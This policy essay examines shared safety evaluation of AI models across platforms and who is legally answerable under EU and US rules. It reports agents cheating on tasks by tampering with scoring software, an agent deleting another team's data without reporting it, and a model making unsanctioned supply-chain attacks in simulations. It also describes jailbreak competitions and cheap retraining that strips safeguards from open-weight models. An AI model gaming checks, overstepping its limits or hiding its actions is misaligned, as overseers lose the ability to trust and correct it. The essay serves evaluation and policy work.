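Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, on subjects from chemical weapons to bias, and reports on 78 models. The company's staff write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result. Anyone who gives credit may reuse the charts and data, so a platform could print the scores on its own model pages.

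*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

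The results vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is the average of 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario, while the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would require differences in at least 16 scenarios. As with the 20-model study, a platform can use these scores to spot a poor model but shouldn't use them to rank the best ones.

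The scores also weaken the case for judging a model by others in its family. In the 20-model study, the largest clear gap within a family was about eight points. In these scores, two Gemini 4 models released within a week of each other differ by more than ten points, and an earlier Gemini model scores far worse than both. Perhaps safety training carries over between a developer's models more reliably for refusals than for agent behaviour.

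The tracker adds results fairly quickly. By 2 December, it had eight for Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on 18 November. But it covers less than the number of reports suggests. Gray Swan had run the cheating test on only 20 models, and even 78 models is about an eighth of OpenRouter's list. The tracker mostly covers models that platforms could already learn something about.

Gray Swan also holds public competitions in which people attack models without being told which ones they are. In the competition of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each model received an average of about 219,000 attempts, from people who could change tactics after each refusal. No platform could recruit that many attackers for every model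 it lists.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the tracker is partly meant to help businesses assess the risks of deploying particular models. Platforms need to assess the same risks, and the tracker is the closest thing to a shared evaluation that exists for well-known models.

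### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, use public money to test selected models. Their staff can sometimes test models in ways that a platform can't. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), AISI tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and both Astra models solved the challenge.

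The results give every platform a good idea of how well the models can hack, but AISI points out that they don't show what customers will experience with the safeguards on. The institutes concentrate on national security, so platforms can rely on them for some of the hardest tests but need another source for the rest.

They could also share their methods. Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it would work with NIST on shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing. Microsoft also has agreements that let outside experts examine its own models and systems through CAISI and AISI. These agreements don't provide testing for the thousands of models from other companies in Foundry, but other platforms could use the shared datasets if the partners publish them.

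Depending on an institute is risky, because politics can interrupt its access to models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

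The Trump administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers could again give AISI their models before release. The reversal came too late for AISI to test the September models in advance, because they had already been public for nearly three weeks.

AISI had not lost access to everything. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports tests that AISI ran before the model's release. Either those tests came before the White House's request or the request didn't cover Astra. The December results show that OpenAI has continued to cooperate with AISI, but they don't establish whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did on 17 November. It is less clear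 whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models early.

### Common specifications and outside testers

Platforms could also agree on what evidence a developer must provide. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write standard conformity specifications for AI. These specifications list requirements in enough detail for an independent assessor to check whether a product meets them. Microsoft is a founding member of the Appia Foundation.

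For a model, such a document could require the developer to report attack success rates with and without its filter, and to identify the exact version and numerical precision it tested. A platform could then reuse the report without having to ask the developer for missing details. The foundation would define what evidence is needed, while developers or assessors would do the testing and presumably pay for it. The foundation can't shorten anyone's queue until it finishes a specification and developers adopt it.

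Through its External Red Team Alliance, Microsoft pays outsiders to look for problems that its own staff might miss. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the program's two parts. The company has funded 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they research. It is also building a network of specialists to help with red teaming where it lacks expertise, such as in particular languages or regions.

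The second part could be useful to other platforms, especially for languages that Microsoft's own filter doesn't cover. But Microsoft hasn't promised to share what these specialists find. If it keeps the results to itself, the network will improve Microsoft's testing, but other platforms will still have to do as much testing as before.

Microsoft's gifts to university labs are small. NYU's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), and so did Professor Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026). If all 18 labs got that much, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total. At $50 an hour, $25,000 would pay one person to review outputs for about three months. The money is unrestricted, which protects the labs' independence and is good for research. But a platform can't plan its listings around their work, because they have no obligation to test a particular model or meet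 a launch date.

### Reporting flaws that affect several models

Platforms can share individual discoveries even if they never agree on a full test. Suppose a tester finds that a new way of disguising requests defeats one model. The same trick may work on 50 others. A shared reporting system could handle it in three steps:

1. The tester privately sends a coordinator the exact prompts, the model's version and the settings.
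2. The coordinator passes the prompts to developers and platforms, which run them on their own models. A few hundred prompts per model would take hours.
3. The companies retrain affected models, adjust their filters or restrict access. The coordinator publishes the details once most of them have had time to act.

Security researchers already report software flaws in a similar way, and Microsoft cites that system as a precedent for its alliance. The large platforms don't seem to have a common system for reporting harmful model behaviour. Microsoft has helped produce some of the material for one, a public dataset of over 200,000 attack prompts that try to plant instructions in the text an AI system reads.

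*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a related system for reporting harm after release. For example, if a hijacked agent emailed a customer's records to a stranger, the company that built the agent could report the incident to a central body. Such reports would start to show whether listing models early has hurt anyone.

Sharing reports of flaws is probably the cheapest of these proposals and the quickest to help. But it requires trust, because the coordinator would be sending working attacks to dozens of companies before anyone had fixed the problem. A leak would do the most damage with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

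### Getting permission to test

A shared evaluation also needs permission to attack the models, which an ordinary customer account may not provide. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* forbids red-teaming models on its service without prior approval. The ban covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and any other attempt to make a model break its terms of service. Customers who ignore it risk losing access to a model, a provider or all of OpenRouter.

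Applicants have to email a description of their work, the models and providers they want to test, their techniques and their timetable. Approval generally takes five business days, and OpenRouter doesn't guarantee it. At the April rate, about seven new models not listed in the application would arrive during the wait.

OpenRouter has a fair reason for requiring approval, since most developers' and providers' terms don't support red teaming and a gateway can't waive another company's rules. Approval lets OpenRouter warn the providers so that they don't ban the researcher. But the policy prevents outsiders from secretly mixing test prompts with ordinary traffic to catch a host that behaves differently when tested.

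A standing approval would solve most of this. OpenRouter could vet an evaluator once and then let it attack any model from the day it is listed, within agreed limits. The providers would have to consent. OpenRouter is well placed to ask them because it already deals with all of them.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, which are rules that protect people who test in good faith. On a gateway, these rules need to bind every company in the chain and protect testers from losing access as well as from being sued, because a provider can end a test by closing the tester's account.

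### How much access evaluators need

Permission to send prompts is enough for some tests but not for all. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They can send prompts and read outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
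| 2 | They can also see some internals, such as the probabilities of different words, and get substantial information | A large improvement in ability |
| 3 | They can examine all the internals, retrain the model and get comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Evaluators who have to wait for the public release are worse off than those at level 1, because filters hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep their samples too small. Evaluators with early access can also be short of time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of testing periods that extends to more than 20 business days, which is long enough to design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong.

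Developers reasonably object to giving outsiders more access because evaluators could leak trade secrets or security details, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and one employee who coordinates the work. Evaluators can also examine parts of a model through a restricted interface without holding its weights. These measures are probably adequate for a few trusted evaluators, but some of the more ambitious privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for the largest models.

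A few evaluators have recently gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Every platform that lists Claude could use those assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face that could make the platform one of the evaluators.

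This arrangement is new and may achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it could fail if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's version will create meaningful oversight. The arrangement also covers only a few frontier companies and concentrates on severe risks.

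Cloud platforms could themselves give evaluators deep access to open-weight models. A platform that hosts the weights can let an approved evaluator inspect and retrain a copy without waiting for the developer, if the licence allows it. The evaluator would still lack information about the training data, which only the developer has.

### Evaluating thousands of open-weight models

No evaluator can give every model on Hugging Face the attention an employee would. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) treats evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem and calls for infrastructure that balances thoroughness with efficiency. The obstacles it identifies are the number of models, the variety of their designs and the constant arrival of new ones.

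A rough calculation suggests that a basic screen is possible. Hugging Face gained about 2,500 models a day in early 2026, and roughly 14% of its models have at least 200 downloads. If the same share of new models reached that level, evaluators would need to screen about 360 a day. Giving each model 300 harmful prompts would produce 108,000 replies a day. A judge model could label them all, and people could read a random 1% in about nine hours.

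The computing would be harder to arrange than the reading. Popular models are already running on someone's servers, but evaluators would have to load most of these 360 themselves. Unusual designs also need different software, and any code the uploader supplies needs a sandbox. This work is worth sharing because one well-built system could serve every platform that takes models from Hugging Face.

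Evaluators could save more work if they knew which models descend from which. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. With a reliable family tree, evaluators could test a parent model thoroughly, then use a short screen to compare its descendants with it. Anyone who found a flaw in a Qwen model could also warn every platform that hosts a derivative, even a renamed one.

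The parent's test should include tampering, meaning that evaluators retrain or otherwise alter the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against harmful retraining before release. They found that outside red teams can usually undo tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps of retraining. Even an attack of several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

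A single attack is cheap, but evaluators would need to try many learning rates, datasets and methods, and nobody yet knows which combinations are redundant. If one team shared its finding that a model's safeguards fail after a $20 attack, other platforms wouldn't need to repeat the test. They could assume that altered copies will appear and screen for them.

### Can platforms trust a shared result?

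When a test is well known, developers can train their models to do well on it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This works less well for closed models, because an evaluator usually has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them.

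Evaluators could use cloud platforms to test models without showing the prompts to the models' developers. Amazon, for example, runs Bedrock models in accounts that the developers can't access. Evaluators should also replace some of the prompts regularly and compare results on the old and new ones. If a model fails 3 of 300 old prompts and 30 of 300 new ones of similar difficulty, the old score is no longer good evidence of the model's safety, whether or not the developer cheated.

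Relying on one test also means that all the platforms can miss the same fault. Suppose a full test misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If 20 platforms test separately, an average of four will miss it, but if they share one test, there is a 20% chance that all 20 will miss it. With separate testing, some platforms would probably catch the fault, although this helps the others only if they hear about it.

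Platforms can guard against this by having three teams test each model with different methods. If the teams' mistakes were independent, all three would miss the fault only 0.8% of the time. Three full tests of each of the ten models would take 60 team-weeks, and the platforms' own checks would take another 20. The total of 80 is still a fifth of the 400 team-weeks that separate testing requires. The teams' mistakes won't be fully independent, especially if the teams all use the same judge model or collection of prompts, so they should have to use different ones.

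The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, also calls for several evaluation organisations to take part and publish their disagreements. A platform could learn a lot from these disagreements. If one team reports a failure rate of 1% and another 15%, somebody should find out why before the platform starts routing requests to the model automatically.

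A more awkward problem is that Gray Swan sells testing and protection to the "frontier labs" building AI, the same companies it ranks, according to its page *Research-First AI Security*. Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine Claude system cards that drew on its research. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the cheating test.

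The ranking may still be right. A 62-point difference is hard to produce through subtle favouritism, and Microsoft's own tests also found Grok models less safe than others, though those tests covered different behaviour. But outsiders can't check private test items, so they have to trust Gray Swan more than they would trust an evaluator with no such ties. An auditor with access to the items could reduce the need for that extra trust without making them public.

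The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and to refuse any payment that depends on the findings. Those rules leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that even the AI Evaluator Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, overlooks pending job offers and past consulting, although it checks evaluators' employment. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report for fear of not being invited back.

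Multi-model platforms could reduce that fear. If they paid evaluators from a common fund and gave them standing permission to test every listed model, a developer couldn't punish a harsh report by cutting off access after release. It could still withhold early access and details of training. Platforms have their own bias, since they earn money from the models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in some of the developers. The fund should pay a fixed fee, choose evaluators by rotation and publish all results. Developers could still offer evaluators jobs, so evaluators would need a waiting period before accepting one.

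Shared results also go out of date. A published score should include the model's exact version, the test settings and the test date, and should expire when the developer changes the model. Pooling results can make those changes easier to detect. One platform sending 100 harmful prompts a day would need nearly three weeks on average to notice a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Twenty such platforms pooling their results would have 2,000 replies a day. If they set an alarm at 35 failures a day, they would have about an 80% chance of noticing the rise on the first day and would expect a false alarm less than once every 18 months.

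The pooled alarm works only if the platforms serve the same version of the model with the same safeguards, for instance by forwarding requests to the developer's own service. A platform with its own filter or a lower-precision copy of the model would need a separate count.

Finally, a shared verdict may leave nobody responsible, because the evaluator can say it only measured the model and each platform can say it relied on the evaluator. The simplest remedy is to share measurements and leave the verdict to the platforms. The evaluator would publish failure rates, methods and corrections, and be responsible for their accuracy. Each platform would set its own minimum standard, check its own set-up and name the person who approved the listing.

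This also suits platforms with different customers, since a single pass mark would not fit them all. A 5% failure rate on insecure code might be tolerable in a catalogue for security researchers, who know what to expect, but not in a coding assistant that chooses the model for a student.

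## Who is legally answerable for an untested model?

Under the EU's AI Act, as of December 2026, a platform can usually offer another company's text model even if nobody has tested it for safety. The Act places most duties for a model on its developer and requires safety testing only for the most capable models. In the United States, the federal government has vetted some advanced models before release, but the executive order on vetting places no duties on platforms.

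### Four roles under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions:

- The provider of a general-purpose model develops it, or has someone develop it, and makes it available in the EU under its own name.
- The provider of an AI system does the same with a system such as a chatbot or coding assistant, often one built on another company's model.
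- A distributor makes someone else's AI system available in the EU.
- A deployer uses an AI system in its work, as a hospital does when its staff consult an assistant.

OpenRouter calls a company that runs somebody else's model a "provider", but running the model doesn't make it one under the Act. It doesn't make the company a distributor either, because that role exists only for AI systems, and according to the law firm Freshfields, general-purpose models have no equivalent of importers or distributors. The Act therefore has no role for a company that only passes on someone else's model, which is what catalogues and gateways mostly do.

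According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. The documentation must cover the tests the provider ran and their results, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Providers also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act requires providers to run adversarial tests only if their model poses "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers have lighter duties for some later versions of these models under the "similarly safe or safer" rule.

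### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
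|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Model providers | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to mark content |
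| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Providers, importers, distributors and deployers | From December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products |

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

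The new ban comes closest to a duty to test before listing. It covers systems designed to make such material. It also covers systems that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get to make it, if the provider hasn't added adequate safeguards. According to the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they are up to date and "demonstrably" prevent this output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company can hardly demonstrate that without testing, so one that adds an image model to its design product's menu should check that its safeguards still work with that model.

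The preamble allows red teaming for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, so a platform has to check that law before it starts testing.

### Where each kind of platform fits

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a model's provider. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In one example, a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, and the developer, rather than the repository's owner, is the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't become the provider of models that other people upload.

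The same reasoning probably applies to most third-party models in Foundry and Bedrock. Microsoft didn't develop DeepSeek R1 and doesn't sell it under a Microsoft name, so hosting the weights shouldn't make Microsoft its provider. Microsoft is the provider of its own Phi models, and Amazon is the provider of its Nova models.

A gateway is even less likely to be a provider, since it doesn't run the models. But if it adds a chat page under its own name, it probably becomes the provider of an AI system. Automatic routing might have the same effect, because the customer is using the platform's own service rather than a model the customer chose. None of the Commission's examples covers routing.

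GitHub Copilot is a clearer case because GitHub combines the models with its own prompts, filters and interface, which makes it the provider of an AI system whichever model Copilot uses. OpenAI and Anthropic remain the providers of their models. As a system provider, however, GitHub has few testing duties, because an ordinary coding assistant isn't a high-risk system.

### Renaming and retraining

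From December 2027, a company will become a system's provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. For example, a recruiter that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants will take on the provider's duties.

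The Act has no equivalent rule for renaming a general-purpose model. To count as the provider, a platform must have developed the model or had it developed, so one that only renamed an open-weight model might not qualify. A court could disagree, especially if customers could not tell who had made the model.

The Commission does, however, regard a company that retrains a model as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

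That is a great deal of computing. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have used:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A platform would have to retrain this model on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of its original training compute. Removing its refusals might take 10 million tokens, which is less than a millionth of that compute. The threshold therefore misses the change that worries safety testers most. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still act if a small modification greatly increased systemic risk, although its FAQ describes the threshold as if it were the only criterion.

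The threshold is much lower if the company retraining the model neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the developer used. For a model without systemic risk, it is then a third of 10^23 operations, more than 60 times lower than in the example. It is unclear whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends keeping a running total in case they do.

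Most of what a platform does to models, such as rounding the weights or adding a filter, involves little or no training and is unlikely to make the platform a provider.

### An absent developer and an untested model

Suppose a gateway in Berlin forwards requests to the 70-billion-parameter model above. The developer has no office in the EU. It uploaded the weights to Hugging Face in 2026 under a free and open-source licence and has published no safety tests.

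The developer is the provider, wherever it is based, because it made the model available in the EU by uploading it. A provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, but the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk. They also don't have to document their models' tests. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but neither shows whether the model will give dangerous instructions.

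The gateway has no duty to do the missing safety testing if it only forwards text. A customer that builds a support assistant on the model becomes the provider of an AI system, but mainly has to meet the transparency rules. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone in the chain to test the model for safety.

Changing the facts changes the answer:

- If the developer charges for commercial use, it loses the exemption. It must then appoint a representative and document its tests, though it still doesn't have to publish them.
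- If training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must evaluate the model and test it adversarially, even if the licence is free. The gateway still doesn't have to check that it has done so.
- If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the company that builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. That could be the gateway, if it runs a chat page, or a customer that never read the licence. The new provider would probably also lose the open-source exemption, since a licence that shuts out a whole region is hardly free and open. It would then have to document the training of a model it didn't train.

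The last variation is the most dangerous for European businesses, and a gateway could easily prevent it by reading the licence before listing the model.

Enforcement is weak in all these cases. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, have it recalled, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are directed at providers, and a developer with no office or assets in Europe might ignore them. The Commission could easily reach the gateway, but the gateway has broken none of the model rules.

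### Federal vetting in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
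3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing for developing, releasing or distributing models. Platforms distribute models, so the order can't be used to require them to get a licence before listing one.

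Events that month looked less voluntary. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 at first. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

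Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The order supports part of her criticism, since the framework it describes was voluntary and the agencies hadn't finished it.

The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published it a month later. The limits on customers don't apply to every advanced model. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was public and GitHub was offering Claude Fable 5.2 in Copilot.

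None of this requires platforms to test models, but it can affect which models they sell, because a gateway can't forward requests to a model that its developer has taken offline. A cloud company that hosts the weights might also receive its own directive. The federal process can't replace platforms' own tests, because its benchmark is classified and covers only cyber abilities, not whether a model discriminates against job applicants or encourages self-harm.

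### What contracts can and cannot move

Platforms' terms assign much of the responsibility that the law leaves open. Bedrock's customers accept AI21 Labs' terms for its models, so a complaint about a model's behavior would probably have to go to AI21, while AWS would answer for the service that runs the model. Customers are responsible for the generated content.

Foundry's division of models into two classes has a similar effect. Customers have the weakest claim against Microsoft for the models it knows least about, because Microsoft doesn't sell those under its own terms. That is sensible for Microsoft, but a small company that uses one must rely on a developer that may be on another continent and may have promised nothing.

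Under the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by renaming one, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The Act lets companies agree on a different division of duties only in the case of renaming. In the other two cases, a contract can't transfer the provider's role. The regulator can still fine the company, though the company may be able to recover the money from its supplier under their contract.

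From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the company that supplies its model, covering information, technical access and other help. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A catalogue that supplies a model for a bank's credit-scoring system could well fall under this rule. If so, it would have to give the bank enough information to comply with the Act, which would be difficult if neither the catalogue nor the developer had tested the model.

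Terms also don't bind people who never accepted them. A job applicant whom an assistant rejects unfairly has no contract with AWS, AI21 or the company that built the assistant, and can still rely on discrimination law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and doesn't let manufacturers use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. It covers physical injury and some damage to property or data, but not discrimination, so it won't help the job applicant. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

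### Should platforms have to test before listing?

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes an early case that shows why the question is difficult. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, post there over 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it on the site.

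Hugging Face had no policy for such a model. Three days later, its chief executive criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without the one-click features. Staff then decided to block it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could indeed have used this one to study or detect hate speech.

A test before listing would have exposed GPT-4chan's behaviour immediately. A graduate student who tried it four times with harmless tweets got a racial slur on the first attempt and an antisemitic conspiracy theory on the third. But the test wouldn't have settled what to do about a model whose purpose was to imitate hateful posts. A duty to test is easier to justify than a duty to reject, because a platform can measure what a model writes much better than it can predict how people will use it.

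Gorwa and Veale argue that regulators could usefully act through platforms, provided they do so carefully and proportionately. The Berlin gateway shows why regulators might want to. The developer is out of reach, the customers may not know how to test, and the platform earns money from every request and could test once for all of them. Competition strengthens the case, since a platform that waits for results may lose business to one that doesn't. A testing duty that applied to every platform would remove that disadvantage.

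The main objection to making hubs test every model is the amount of work. At two team-weeks per model, testing the 2,500 models added to Hugging Face in a single day would take 5,000 team-weeks. A hub with that duty would have to turn away most hobbyists and small research groups, while large developers could pay for the tests themselves. Some users would move to hosts the law doesn't cover, which might have no filters.

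A legal duty to test could also produce bad tests. If the law required only "testing", a platform could run 20 easy prompts and advertise the model as tested. Customers might then trust it more than a model labelled as untested. Developers might also test less, assuming the platform would catch their mistakes. The law would have to specify which harms to test for, the minimum number of prompts and what the platform must publish, and regulators would have to update it as attacks changed.

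These objections are strong against requiring a full test for every upload, but much weaker against a duty that grows with the platform's control. A hub could scan files and state that nobody has tested a model's behaviour. A cloud company that charges for running a model could give it a short screen and publish the result. A company whose product chooses the model for its users could be required to complete a full test first. The extra cost would fall mostly on companies that already have testing staff and earn money from the models.

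The EU could begin by extending the distributor's role from AI systems to general-purpose models. Before listing a model, a distributor would check who its provider is, whether the licence allows use in the EU, and whether any safety results exist. If no results existed, it would have to run a short safety screen or tell customers plainly that the model is untested. The Berlin gateway could do all of this in a day.
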